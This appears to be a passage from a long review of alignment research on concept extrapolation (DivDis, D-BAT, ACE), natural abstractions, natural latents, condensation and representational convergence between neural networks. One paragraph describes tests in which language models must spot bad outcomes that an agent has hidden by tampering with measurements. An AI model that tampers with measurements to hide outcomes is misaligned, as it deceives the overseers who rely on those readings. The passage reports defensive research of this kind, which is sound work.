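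Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods independently in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, using the published code. On pictures that combined digits with photographs, D-BAT did best when the two features conflicted in every unlabelled picture, and DivDis did best when they conflicted in half. At other proportions, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points. The choice of network mattered almost as much. On two other datasets, the second-best network scored 10 to 20 points below the best, and no single network was best on both. Adding heads didn't close the gap. With the second-best network on the bird pictures, DivDis scored 49.4% on the worst group with two heads and 48.4% with five.

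Benoit and colleagues also proved that disagreement is not enough by itself. A sufficiently flexible network can fit the training labels and still sort 100 new pictures into two classes in any of the 2¹⁰⁰ possible ways. One can choose 199 of these classifiers so that any two agree on at most half of the new pictures, yet none does better than guessing. In practice, these methods can work with two heads because networks already favour some features over others.

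Which features D-BAT favours depends partly on the network. In one experiment, Benoit and colleagues kept the labelled training pictures fixed and changed only the unlabelled ones that D-BAT used. With one unlabelled set, a plain network got 89.2% right and ResNet18, a design made for images, got 56.7%. With the other, the plain network got 55.4% and ResNet18 got 77.0%. They chose the misleading features to suit each design, so the results show that such reversals can happen but not how often. The results are still evidence against the view that the world alone determines which features a learner picks up.

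### Aligned AI returns to the coin

In their 2023 paper *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues claimed to have solved the CoinRun problem with a proprietary method called ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation). They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a program that did nothing except run and jump to the right.

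The ACE agent first explored 50 of the new levels without any reward and saved images from the first 50 time-steps. The algorithm compared these images with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. The researchers made two agents from these rewards.

| Agent | Guidance about the goal in the new levels | Levels in which it got the coin |
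|---|---|---|
| Always goes right | None | 55.50% |
| Standard | None | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE | None (it maximises the average of the two candidates) | 65.42% |
| ACE | A person picks the right candidate from two pictures | 71.70% |

Armstrong had suggested combining conflicting values cautiously. The prudent agent does this in a simple way, and it helped here. The agents' behavior in individual levels also suggests that the ACE agent's goal had changed, not just its skill. In one level, the standard agent jumped up and down against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent turned back and collected the coin.

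It is still too strong to call the problem solved, since the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. Armstrong and colleagues didn't train an agent on the true reward in the new levels for comparison, so it is hard to tell how many of these misses came from pursuing the wrong goal and how many from poor play. The best agent also needed a person to make a choice, which gave it a small amount of information about the goal, even though it received no reward from the game.

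### Results from 2025

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) described a version of ACE for classifiers in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*. The user sets a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of new cases on which the candidate concepts disagree. Training begins with two heads that differ slightly by chance. With 100 happy-faces pictures and a bound of 10%, the algorithm finds the five pictures most likely to get "happy" from the first head and "sad" from the second, and the five most likely to get the reverse. It pushes the heads further apart only on those ten pictures. When this works, the small initial difference grows into two distinct classifiers.

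They tested the method on six image and text datasets, with mix rates from 10% to 100%. ACE did better than DivDis and D-BAT when the bound was no higher than the true rate and fairly close to it. With a bound of 50%, it did poorly when the true rate was lower. They also tested it on the bird pictures with some mismatched backgrounds left in the training data. ACE with the 50% bound identified 92.8% of the birds and 90.7% of the backgrounds, compared with 91.0% and 72.9% for DivDis. With the 10% bound, ACE's score for backgrounds fell to 74.0%.

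Two of the researchers worked at Aligned AI, which also paid for part of the work, so the test was not independent. In the comparison across datasets, the researchers used the true test labels to decide which head stood for which concept, so those scores measure whether the right concept was among the candidates, not whether a user could have picked it out. Daniels and colleagues also warn that the heads may learn to disagree about an unrelated feature.

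ACE draws its boundaries where there are few cases. Daniels and colleagues justify this by appealing to the natural abstraction hypothesis and assuming that human concepts also have their boundaries in such gaps. Photographs of faces might well have such a gap, since few expressions are halfway between smiling and not smiling. So Armstrong's own remedy for splintering works best if Wentworth is at least partly right. If cases of harm or consent shade into one another without a gap, there is no special reason to expect ACE to find the boundary that people would want.

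The same researchers also tried ACE on language models, with a task similar to Armstrong's sorting system and its detectors. A model trains on cases where every measurement is accurate, then has to distinguish good outcomes from bad ones that an agent has hidden by tampering with the measurements. The models had 350 million and 1 billion parameters, which was very small by 2025 standards. ACE came within one percentage point of the best method on one dataset. On the other, it fell further behind but still beat the simpler baselines. The best method detects tampering from traces it leaves in the separate measurements. ACE does not use these traces, so it might still work against an agent that leaves none, but Daniels and colleagues did not test that.

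### Coincidences that nobody planned

In most of these experiments, the researchers chose two features, made them coincide, and then supplied new data in which they did not. They also told the algorithm to look for two candidates. Armstrong said on AXRP that the number two reflects a human judgement about which features matter. An AI that encounters a new kind of mind has no such judgement to guide it.

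In one test, Lee and colleagues trained DivDis to recognise tumours in images from some hospitals and tested it on images from another. This came closer to ordinary conditions because nobody had chosen what would differ between the hospitals. DivDis got 90.4% right, and the next best method got 86.7%. But this test, too, had a definite answer for each image, and the researchers had given DivDis unlabelled images from the new hospital in advance.

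Armstrong hoped that a good world model could provide some of the missing candidates. Suppose an AI gets its reward for videos of happy people. The best-fitting explanation is that the reward is for the videos themselves. Armstrong strongly believed, but had not proven, that the explanation "there are real people, and they are sometimes happy" fits almost as well, and much better than explanations involving stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. If so, designers could rule out the videos and be left with something close to what they wanted.

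Someone would then have to choose between the remaining candidates. This was easy in CoinRun because the designers had always wanted the agent to get the coin. It would be much harder for the one-minute programs that report being happy, because the person choosing may never have had a view on whether such programs count.

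## Why redundant information should yield shared concepts

The classifiers in the last section could use any feature that fit their labels, and which one they used depended partly on the network. Wentworth expects a learner to have much less freedom when it has to predict many parts of the world from one another. A learner can discover most facts about an object only by examining one exact spot, but it can discover a few from many places, so learners that look in different places can still find the same few.

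Wentworth calls information *redundant* when one can recover it from many separate parts of a system, and he proposes that natural abstractions are all functions of redundant information. In his example of a rotating gear, one can calculate the whole gear's rotation speed from any small patch of the metal by averaging the velocities of the patch's atoms and dividing by its distance from the axis. But a single atom's velocity is mostly heat, and measurements on the far side of the gear won't reveal it.

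### How detail gets lost

Chan, Lang and Jenner restate his explanation in *Natural Abstractions*. Objects affect only their immediate surroundings, so information about one place can reach a distant place only through everything in between. Each step adds untracked disturbances, and chaos magnifies them, so most of the detail is lost over even a moderate distance.

Wentworth compares this to the game of Telephone, in which players pass a whispered message down a line. Suppose the message is a yes or a no, and each player has a 10% chance of passing on the opposite. The message is right 90% of the time after one player and 55% after ten, and after twenty it is hardly better than a guess. A message reaches the end of a long line intact only if nearly every player passes it on nearly perfectly.

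In his physical version, someone tries to measure a toaster's temperature from the air some distance away, and the layers of air correspond to the players. The air is cooler than the toaster, but the person can correct for the difference if it is predictable. Random currents, however, destroy the information.

Information can also survive imprecise copying if there are enough copies. Suppose someone cuts a piece of string to match an old one, throws the old one away and repeats this, with a small random error each time. After 100 rounds, the typical error in the length is ten times that of a single cut. If they instead cut two new pieces to match each old one, the number of pieces doubles every round. Any single piece is still as far off as before, but the average length of all the pieces stays within about one cut's error of the original, however many rounds there are.

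### The telephone theorem

Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂ and so on the later ones. Each message depends on the earlier ones only through the one just before it. The *telephone theorem* is that each message Mₙ has a summary, fₙ(Mₙ), which keeps everything Mₙ reveals about M₀, and that these summaries converge as n grows. The summary can be the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would give to each possible original message after hearing Mₙ.

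The theorem holds because no player can know more about the original than the previous player passed on. The information about M₀ therefore never increases from one step to the next, and it can't fall below zero, so it must level off. Eventually the loss at each step becomes negligible, and someone who hears Mₙ₊₁ will have nearly the same beliefs about M₀ as someone who hears Mₙ.

Wentworth sketched a proof, and Chan, Lang and Jenner supplied the first full one about a year and a half later. They also warn against reading too much into the result. Wentworth sometimes summarised it by claiming that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run, and that only quantities exactly equal in two parts of a system can conserve it. As he pointed out, his own string example is an exception, because the average length changes slightly in every round yet carries information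 about the original string indefinitely.

The theorem also puts no limit on the size of the summary. A line of players who made no mistakes would pass on an entire encyclopedia, and the theorem would still hold. Showing that the surviving information is small requires a further fact about our universe.

Another difficulty is that the summary depends on which layers one chooses between the start and the end. Wentworth tried to remove this dependence with a procedure called *resampling*. Start with measurements of many patches of the gear. Discard one and replace it with a random draw from whatever the other patches make probable, then do the same to another patch, and continue for a long time. The jiggling of individual atoms soon bears no relation to the original measurements. But each new draw has to fit the rotation speed of the remaining patches, so the speed survives. (With finitely many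 patches, even the speed drifts eventually, though more patches make the drift slower.)

Wentworth argued that distant parts of the system are independent given all the information that survives resampling, whichever layers we choose. He only sketched the proof and left the difficult limits for a mathematician to work out. He later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that another theorem in the same essay had an incorrect proof and might be false.

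### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, developed a version that needs no long distances. Let X₁ and X₂ be two things that a learner can observe, such as two patches of the gear. A latent variable Λ is a *natural latent* over them if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- *Redundancy*: X₁ by itself determines Λ, and so does X₂ by itself.

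A variable can satisfy mediation and still include detail that X₁ and X₂ don't share. A complete record of X₁ is an example, because someone who has it learns nothing more about X₁ from X₂. A variable can also satisfy redundancy but leave out some of what the parts share. In a photograph of a red bicycle, each small patch of the frame may be enough to tell the colour, but the patches may have other things in common, such as the lighting. A variable that meets both conditions is the smallest possible mediator and the largest possible redundant variable.

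Suppose a coin lands heads with probability either 0.2 or 0.8, each equally likely in advance, and someone tosses it 100 times. Let X₁ be the first 50 tosses, X₂ the last 50, and Λ the coin's bias. Mediation holds exactly, because the early tosses don't help predict the late ones once the bias is known.

Redundancy very nearly holds, because either half of the tosses almost surely reveals the bias. In 50 tosses, the expected number of heads is 10 if the bias is 0.2 and 40 if it is 0.8, with a standard deviation of about 2.8 in both cases. A coin with bias 0.2 gives 25 or more heads only about twice in a million sets of 50. Seeing either half reduces our uncertainty about the bias from one bit to about 0.000005 bits on average.

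A single toss leaves 0.72 bits, so the example uses halves. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for 1,000 rolls of a loaded die because their error bounds get worse with more separate observations.

Temperature is a natural latent over well-separated regions of a gas at equilibrium. We can measure the same temperature in any region, and once we know it, knowing the positions and speeds of molecules in one region doesn't help us predict those in another. X₁ and X₂ can also be the same system at two different times, and then the natural latent is whatever the system conserves between them.

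Many pairs of variables have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if X₁ and X₂ each determine some shared quantity and are independent given that quantity. The heights of a father and his adult son are correlated, for example, but neither height determines any fact about the other, so no variable meets both conditions exactly. Much of what people know about one another may be of this kind.

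### Translating between two learners

Wentworth and Lorell use natural latents to work out when one learner's concept must also be available to another. Suppose that Alice and Bob model the same X₁ and X₂ with different latent variables. The theorem assumes that:

- they agree on how to divide what they observe into X₁ and X₂;
- they give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂;
- each one's latent variable mediates between X₁ and X₂.

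Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whichever variable he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

The "if" part holds because Bob's variable must account for everything that X₁ and X₂ share. X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's variable, so Bob's must determine it too. For the "only if" part, Bob can use the complete record of either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable. For Alice's variable to be a function of his in both cases, each record must determine it, which is the redundancy condition.

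Suppose two presses make the coins in the example, one for each bias. Alice thinks about a coin's bias, while Bob has never heard of bias and thinks about which press made the coin. Each can translate the other's concept perfectly. If Bob's concept also includes the day the press made the coin, Alice's is still a function of his, but his is no longer a function of hers.

The conditions only need to hold approximately. Let ε_med measure how far Bob's variable falls short of making X₁ and X₂ independent. (Technically, it is the KL divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions.) Let ε_red be the uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing X₁ alone or X₂ alone, whichever is greater. Then

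H(Λ_Alice | Λ_Bob) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red

where the left-hand side is the uncertainty about Alice's concept that remains once we know Bob's. If Bob's variable is an exact mediator for the two halves of the coin tosses, it leaves at most about 0.00001 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell consider a harder case, in which the bias could be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000 and notes whether most tosses in each batch were heads. The two batches almost always agree, except when the bias is close to one half. Seeing the second batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, so the theorem guarantees that the bias determines that majority to within about 0.12 bits. A learner with the crude concept "mostly heads" can therefore expect a learner with the precise concept of bias to understand the crude one.

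The theorem gives no such guarantee for the classifiers in the last section. They only had to predict labels, so two of them could make different predictions about the rest of the picture.

### When the world changes

Because the theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make the same predictions, it addresses splintering only when a learner replaces its internal variables without changing its predictions about X₁ and X₂. Wentworth and Lorell apply it to changes of scientific theory, arguing that if an old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly, and its concepts were natural latents over them, then any new theory that fully explains the connection between those parts will contain the old concepts in some form. This would rule out one way for a concept to fail under a refinement, but many refinements also change the predictions slightly, as Van der Waals's did. A small disagreement would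 probably add only a small error, but the theorem as stated assumes exact agreement.

A change in the world is a different problem. Suppose every toss now comes from a different coin, and half of the coins favour heads and half favour tails. Each toss is as likely to be heads as tails and doesn't help predict any other. A learner that hasn't noticed the change will still infer a bias. If the first half of the tosses has 27 heads, the learner's odds will be 256 to 1 in favour of a bias of 0.8, and if the second half has 22, they will be 4,096 to 1 in favour of 0.2.

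Alice and Bob could still translate "bias" into "press" and back, but neither word now refers to anything the two halves share. They would have to decide whether "the bias" means the average over all the coins, the bias of the latest coin or nothing at all.

The same thing happens in Armstrong's factory. Let X₁ be an object's colour and shape, and X₂ its texture and glow. In the original factory, X₁ and X₂ each determine whether the object is a rube or a blegg, and the object's kind accounts for everything X₁ and X₂ have in common. "Rube or blegg" is therefore an exact natural latent. Every learner that models the objects fully must have this concept in some form, but it still splinters when the first furred rube arrives.

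### Four claims about shared concepts

A learner may be able to translate a concept without using it. Wentworth and Lorell give two informal reasons, neither proved as a theorem, why learners might come to use natural latents. A learner with limited capacity needs the smallest summary that still predicts one part of the world from another, and a learner that has to cope with missing or faulty inputs should rely on information it can get from any one of them.

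*Natural Abstractions* divides the claim that learners share concepts into four parts, which can be true or false separately.

| Label | Claim | Example or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Most learners use concepts from the same fairly small stock of information | The vast majority of information is outside this stock, and none of them track it |
| 1b | The concepts in this stock are roughly discrete | Learners may differ slightly over a concept, but not so much that it merges with another |
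| 1c | Any sufficiently general learner can acquire all of them | Someone who has never seen snow gets the idea from very few examples |
| 1d | People and machine-learning models are among these learners | People need not already use every natural abstraction |

Claim 1c matters because people and machines could draw their concepts from the same stock and still share hardly any. Wentworth and Lorell cite the speed at which babies learn words as evidence that something like this claim holds among humans. Since a handful of examples is enough, a baby must have largely worked out the possible meanings before hearing the word. Chan, Lang and Jenner add that a larger mind may track things in more detail than people can follow.

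The theory gives the least support to claim 1b. A blend of a gear's speed and temperature is as redundant as the two quantities are separately, because anyone who can read both from a patch can calculate the blend. At the time of the critique, the mathematics defined only the whole body of redundant information and did not divide it into separate concepts.

The translation theorem doesn't help with this. If speed and temperature together form a natural latent, then so do their sum and difference (in some fixed units), because each pair determines the other. By the same reasoning, the theorem gives anyone who knows the date no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". The choice of variables doesn't affect prediction, but it matters for a goal, because someone who asks a machine to speed up the gear doesn't want it to heat the gear instead.

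### Criticisms and concessions

Chan, Lang and Jenner agree that the universe has good small summaries, and they think that examples and intuition support many of Wentworth's claims. But they complain that the theorems don't add much. The table includes the later work on natural latents.

| Statement | Status |
|---|---|
| Telephone theorem | Full proof in *Natural Abstractions* |
| Far-apart parts are independent given what survives resampling | Sketch only |
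| A natural latent translates between learners who make the same predictions | Full proof by Wentworth and Lorell, with error terms |
| The information that survives is small | No theorem |
| Natural abstractions are roughly discrete | No theorem |
| Training or evolution leads learners to use natural abstractions | No theorem |

Wentworth had called the claim about small summaries "basically proven", but in his reply he conceded that he had been a bit overexcited. He had assumed from his experience with physics that there would be few exactly conserved quantities, and he now thought this was arguably false in general.

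Wentworth also wanted a compact way to represent abstractions, partly to test his hypothesis on real systems. Describing how all the parts of a large system vary together takes an amount of space that grows exponentially with the number of parts. He generalised an old result in statistics, the Koopman-Pitman-Darmois theorem, to show that if a small summary of a system contains all the information in the data about the system's parameters, then most of its variables follow distributions from the exponential family, which are relatively simple to describe. Chan, Lang and Jenner proved this too, apart from some technical conditions. But Wentworth told them that his proof connecting the result to natural abstractions was wrong, and that he thought there was an 80% chance the connection was false.

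He accepted two of their more basic criticisms outright. The early results concerned infinite distances, whereas useful concepts apply over limited ones. A gear's speed, for example, matters a few feet away but not in another galaxy. The critics asked whether abstraction at these intermediate distances has separate levels or changes gradually. The error terms in *Natural Latents* largely address finite cases, but they don't answer that question.

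Wentworth also agreed that the theory left out how learners *represent* information. Some codes are easy to apply and practically impossible to reverse. By the standards of information theory, a message in such a code contains all the information in the original, but someone who has it might never be able to read it. The translation theorem has the same weakness, because it shows that Alice's concept is a function of Bob's without showing that anyone could find or compute the function. Wentworth and Lorell claim only that translation is possible in principle. A reviewer of *Natural Abstractions* similarly said that the theory should consider which concepts a learner can acquire with a realistic amount of data and computation.

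The dispute over the choice of variables remained unresolved. Suppose two particles on a line are always on the same side of some point. The position of either particle reveals which side they are on, so the side is redundant information. But physicists could equally well describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Only the centre of mass then reveals the side, so the same system no longer contains redundant information.

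Wentworth answered that the local structure of the universe strongly favours some ways of dividing it up. Nobody has reason to use variables that each mix the states of five widely separated places, and an agent wouldn't perceive the world that way. How one describes the inside of each place doesn't affect the result. One critic replied that physicists describe large numbers of particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it, which seemed reasonable to the critic. The critic also pointed out that many small, overlapping local changes of description can add up to one that involves the whole system.

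Wentworth's answer is fairly convincing for gears, since a patch of metal is an obvious unit. It is harder to apply to a concept like harm, where people may disagree about which parts of the world to compare. *Natural Latents* assumes that Alice and Bob already agree on those parts.

### Condensation

In 2025, Sam Eisenstat offered another argument for shared concepts, a mathematical theory called *condensation*, which Abram Demski explains in *Condensation* (2025). Ordinary data compression makes a file as short as possible, but one usually has to unpack the whole file before using any of it. Eisenstat looked instead for the arrangement of information that makes a range of questions easy to answer.

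Demski describes an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The goal is to minimize the total amount of text the clerk fetches. If questions about fluid mechanics and population dynamics both depend on differential equations, putting the equations in a shared notebook with both tags reduces that total, because otherwise a visitor who asks about both subjects gets the same material twice.

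The coin example illustrates this with two questions, "what were the first 50 tosses?" and "what were the last 50?" The entries show the average number of bits the clerk has to fetch.

| Arrangement | One half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|
| A single notebook for everything | 73.2 | 73.2 |
| A separate notebook for each half | 37.1 | 74.2 |
| A notebook for the bias, plus one for the remaining detail of each half | 37.1 | 73.2 |
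| Theoretical minimum | 37.1 | 73.2 |

Only the arrangement with a notebook for the bias has a low bit count in both columns. It exceeds the minimum for one half by about 0.000005 bits, which is also the coin's redundancy error. Eisenstat calls an arrangement a *perfect condensation* if it achieves the minimum for every set of questions. He proved that any two arrangements that come close to this must approximately correspond. If both are perfect condensations, then for any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions together contain the same information in both arrangements. Kirchner, in *Elementary condensation* (2026), summarises this as the claim that there is a right answer to which concepts a body of data contains.

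The two theories turned out in 2026 to be closely connected. Any natural latent provides a condensation in which the shared notebook holds the latent and separate notebooks hold everything else, as in the coin example. Conversely, an approximate condensation yields a weaker kind of natural latent for any group of the original variables. Recovering this latent may require all but one of those variables. Condensation is more general because it can include many shared notebooks, each for a different set of questions, whereas a natural latent is a single variable.

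This gives condensation a partial answer to the problem of blends. If every question about a gear involves both its speed and its temperature, both belong in one notebook and nothing separates them. But a second gear that meshes with the first carries information about the first gear's speed, while the surrounding air carries information about its temperature. Questions about the second gear and the air would therefore require two notebooks with different tags. On this view, speed and temperature are distinct concepts because information about them is found in different places.

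Demski is enthusiastic about the theory but lists several limitations. Some data have no good condensation, even approximately. One example is the results of two fair coin tosses, together with whether they match. Any two of these three facts are independent, so they share no information, yet together they determine the third. Recording all three facts requires only two bits, but recording them in three separate notebooks takes three bits. Condensation also ignores how much computation is needed, as the early work on natural abstractions did.

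The filing rules also seem artificial to Demski. If the clerk could treat each combination of questions as one question with its own notebook, the most efficient plan would be to write out every combined answer separately, without any shared notebooks. Shared concepts might come back if the rules also penalized storage, but that would be a different theory.

Demski points out in *Condensation and relevance* (2026) that condensation, like the theory of natural latents, assumes the two learners already agree on a few variables, such as the readings of scientific instruments, and tries to derive shared concepts from that agreement. In condensation, these variables represent the questions that the learner wants to answer. *Research directions in condensation* (2026) calls Eisenstat's main result the "objectivity theorem", but according to Demski, Eisenstat finds Wentworth's theory too objective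 and is more interested in what different minds have in common than in a uniquely correct way to represent the world. His theorem is compatible with this view because it doesn't guarantee that two people who want to know different things about happiness will end up with the same notebooks.

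## Do separately trained systems form the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem applies to learners that make identical predictions, and no two trained networks do, so experiments have to test whether real networks form the same concepts anyway. Most of that work since 2024 has started from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), which claims that neural networks with different data and different objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and networks recover more of what lies behind them as they grow and learn more tasks. If this is right, a network trained only on text and one trained only on photographs should come to represent the world in much the same way.

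### How to compare two networks

A network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a *representation* or an *embedding*, and gives similar lists to inputs that it treats as similar. Two networks may use lists of different lengths and order the numbers differently, so researchers can't compare the lists directly. Instead, they compare which inputs have similar lists within each network.

The simplest way to compare two networks is to count shared neighbours. For each of 1,024 captioned pictures, researchers find the ten other pictures closest to it in a vision network's representations and the ten captions closest to its caption in a language network's. They then count how many of those ten captions belong to those ten pictures. The average share that match is the *nearest-neighbour overlap*. Identical arrangements score 1, and unrelated ones score about 0.01, because ten items are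 about 1% of the collection.

Other measures use all the items at once. *Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) lists the distance between every pair of items in each network and checks whether the two lists rank the pairs in the same order. *Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) gives most weight to the few directions in which the items vary most.

The alternative is to learn a map from one network to the other. In *model stitching*, researchers join the first layers of one trained network to the last layers of another with a small connecting layer, and test whether the hybrid still works. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi stitched together a network trained on photographs of objects and one trained on photographs of places. The hybrid worked well, and the early layers were more interchangeable than the later ones.

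How much a successful map proves depends on how constrained the map is. Some methods allow only shifts, rotations and changes of scale (*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, 2026), while others assume that only a few concepts are active at a time. A very flexible map proves little by itself. For example, if each text is represented by 768 numbers, a linear map can usually send 500 texts to any 500 targets, so it has to be tested on texts not used to fit it.

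Rotating a network's representation doesn't change its RSA, CKA or nearest-neighbour overlap scores. One network might store a gear's speed and temperature separately while another stores their sum and difference, and the two would still match perfectly. So even a perfect score doesn't show whether natural abstractions are roughly discrete.

Two networks can also get a perfect score while tracking different features that happen to coincide, such as the colour and texture of Armstrong's rubes and bleggs. Philosophers call a related puzzle the *disjunction problem*. If a mental state occurs both when someone sees a horse and when they see a cow on a dark night, the correlation alone doesn't settle whether the state means "horse" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "horse or cow in the dark". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance can't settle this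 for networks either.

### The original evidence

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision networks with different architectures, objectives and training data, and grouped them by how well they did on a broad set of visual tasks. The networks in the strongest group had the most similar representations, while the weak networks differed from one another in many ways.

Huh and colleagues then compared vision networks with language models, using Wikipedia pictures and captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its arrangement of the captions matched the vision networks' arrangement of the pictures. This result is more surprising than the first because most of these vision networks had not trained on any text. But the highest score was only 0.16, or about 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. They left open whether the rest was noise or a major difference still to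 explain.

It is also unclear what the networks are supposed to be converging on. Huh and colleagues suggest statistics about which events tend to occur together, but only as one possibility. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic reading, on the grounds that representations can't turn into the probability distribution of events in the world because that distribution isn't a representation. The objection seems right about the wording, although one could rephrase the hypothesis as a claim about the networks' knowledge of that distribution.

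### Translation without a dictionary

The most striking result suggesting that separately trained systems form the same concepts came from text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built vec2vec, which translates between the embeddings of different text models without ever being shown the same text in both. This is a little like matching two maps of the same country when both have lost their place names and one has been rotated. If the pattern of towns is irregular enough, the maps line up well in only one way.

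The researchers trained vec2vec on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another. Training rewarded translations that a second network couldn't distinguish from the target model's own embeddings, that returned to their starting point when translated back, and that preserved the distances between passages. Removing any one of several parts of this scheme reduced accuracy to zero. Training was also unstable, so the researchers made several attempts and kept the best.

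In the test, vec2vec translated the embedding of a new passage, and Jha and colleagues checked whether the result was closer to the right target than to any of the 8,191 others in the batch. The results below are for pairs of models built on different underlying networks. (The 100% scores for some other pairs mean less, because those models' embeddings already matched almost perfectly without any translation.)

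| What vec2vec translated | Share matched to exactly the right target |
|---|---|
| New passages from the collection used in training | 82–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| Passages into the embeddings of CLIP, a model that learned from pictures and captions | 0–35% |
| Passages out of CLIP's embeddings | 0–72% |

Guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts, so most of these scores are far above chance. The first row is good evidence that text models arrange ordinary English passages in similar ways, even in detail. Scores may drop for medical records partly because the records resemble one another, which makes the exact target harder to pick out. Even so, a translation that works for questions and Wikipedia answers won't necessarily work for other text.

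The two sets of training passages didn't overlap, but they came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. The method relies on this shared source because it aligns two clouds of points by their shape. If one cloud came mostly from recipes and the other mostly from court judgments, the best fit could easily match the wrong texts. Jha and colleagues say their result supports a "strong" Platonic hypothesis, but they restrict the formal version to networks with the same objective and the same kind of data.

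### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that raw similarity scores can be higher for larger networks even when the networks have nothing in common. If a network describes each of 1,024 pictures with several thousand numbers, some of those numbers will match another network's by chance, and measures such as CKA add up these chance matches. Larger networks also have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks give 144 chances of a high score, and two 40-layer networks give 1,600.

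They correct for this by shuffling the captions so they no longer match the pictures, then rerunning the whole analysis, many times over. The score that only 5% of the shuffled runs exceed becomes the new zero. Suppose two networks score 0.40. If the shuffled threshold is 0.05, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.05)/(1 − 0.05), or about 0.37. If the threshold is 0.30, the corrected score is about 0.14.

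Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, following the original procedure. The correlation between CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours but not on the distances between them, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise reports that similarity is linked to ability only on the nearest-neighbour measure.

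### Correcting for sample size

The neighbour result also has a weakness, because it comes from a collection of only 1,024 pictures. The nearest neighbour of a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, in which case both networks match the two because the collection contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections.

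| Size of the collection | Share of ten nearest neighbours in common | Share with the same nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 13.5% | 5.8% |
| 15 million | 0.8% | 0.1% |

With more to choose from, the two networks might make different but sensible choices. For example, the vision network might find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same make of car. Most of the matches that remained in the larger collections were near-duplicates the researchers had failed to remove, such as the same picture cropped slightly differently.

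A larger collection makes the test harder for any pair of networks, so Koepke and colleagues also compared vision networks with each other and language models with each other. These pairs still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Pictures and text also kept their agreement when the neighbourhood grew with the collection to cover the nearest 1%, about the same share as the original ten neighbours out of 1,024. On this reading, even the local agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was fairly coarse, and "neighbour" meant something like "in the same broad category".

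The trend with ability is also weaker than it first appeared. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models under the original conditions, including many newer ones. When they ranked models by their results on reasoning and general knowledge, the newer models didn't follow the older models' trend, and their agreement with vision levelled off. When they ranked models by how well they predicted text, as Huh and colleagues had, the trend partly continued. They used the same vision network throughout this test, so better vision networks might still allow higher agreement.

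The gap may exist because captions leave things out. Huh and colleagues had found that more detailed captions increase agreement, so Koepke and colleagues gave the language models descriptions of up to 500 words. Agreement rose until the descriptions reached 100 to 250 words, then leveled off well below the agreement between two vision networks.

They take this to mean that the two kinds of network share coarse structure but arrange the detail differently. Their results don't fit this neatly. For pictures within a single category, agreement on the ordering of distances reached 77–85% of the level that vision networks reach with one another, and it was about as high for the categories' averages. For all pictures together, it was only 51–58%. So the two kinds of network may differ most in how they compare individual pictures from different categories, for example whether a particular dog is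 closer to a particular sofa or a particular lamp, which few people would have a firm view on.

### Do models group objects as people do?

Agreement between networks matters less for human values than agreement between networks and people. Psychologists measure people's concepts of objects with an odd-one-out task, in which someone sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object supplies the context for comparing the other two. Tomato and milk go together if the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not if it is wine, since milk and wine are both drinks. From many triplets, researchers can work out which properties people rely on without asking them to name any.

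The largest collection of these choices, THINGS, contains 4.7 million made by 12,340 people about 1,854 objects, according to *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025). Researchers can give a model the same task by embedding pictures of the three objects and pairing the two with the most similar embeddings.

People often disagree about the odd one out, so no model could predict their choices perfectly. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) puts the highest possible accuracy at about 67%, compared with 33% for guessing. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) found that concepts taken from the language model LLaMA3-70B scored below this maximum.

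THINGS includes only concrete objects that have English names and are easy to recognise in a photograph, so it can't show whether a model shares anyone's concept of harm.

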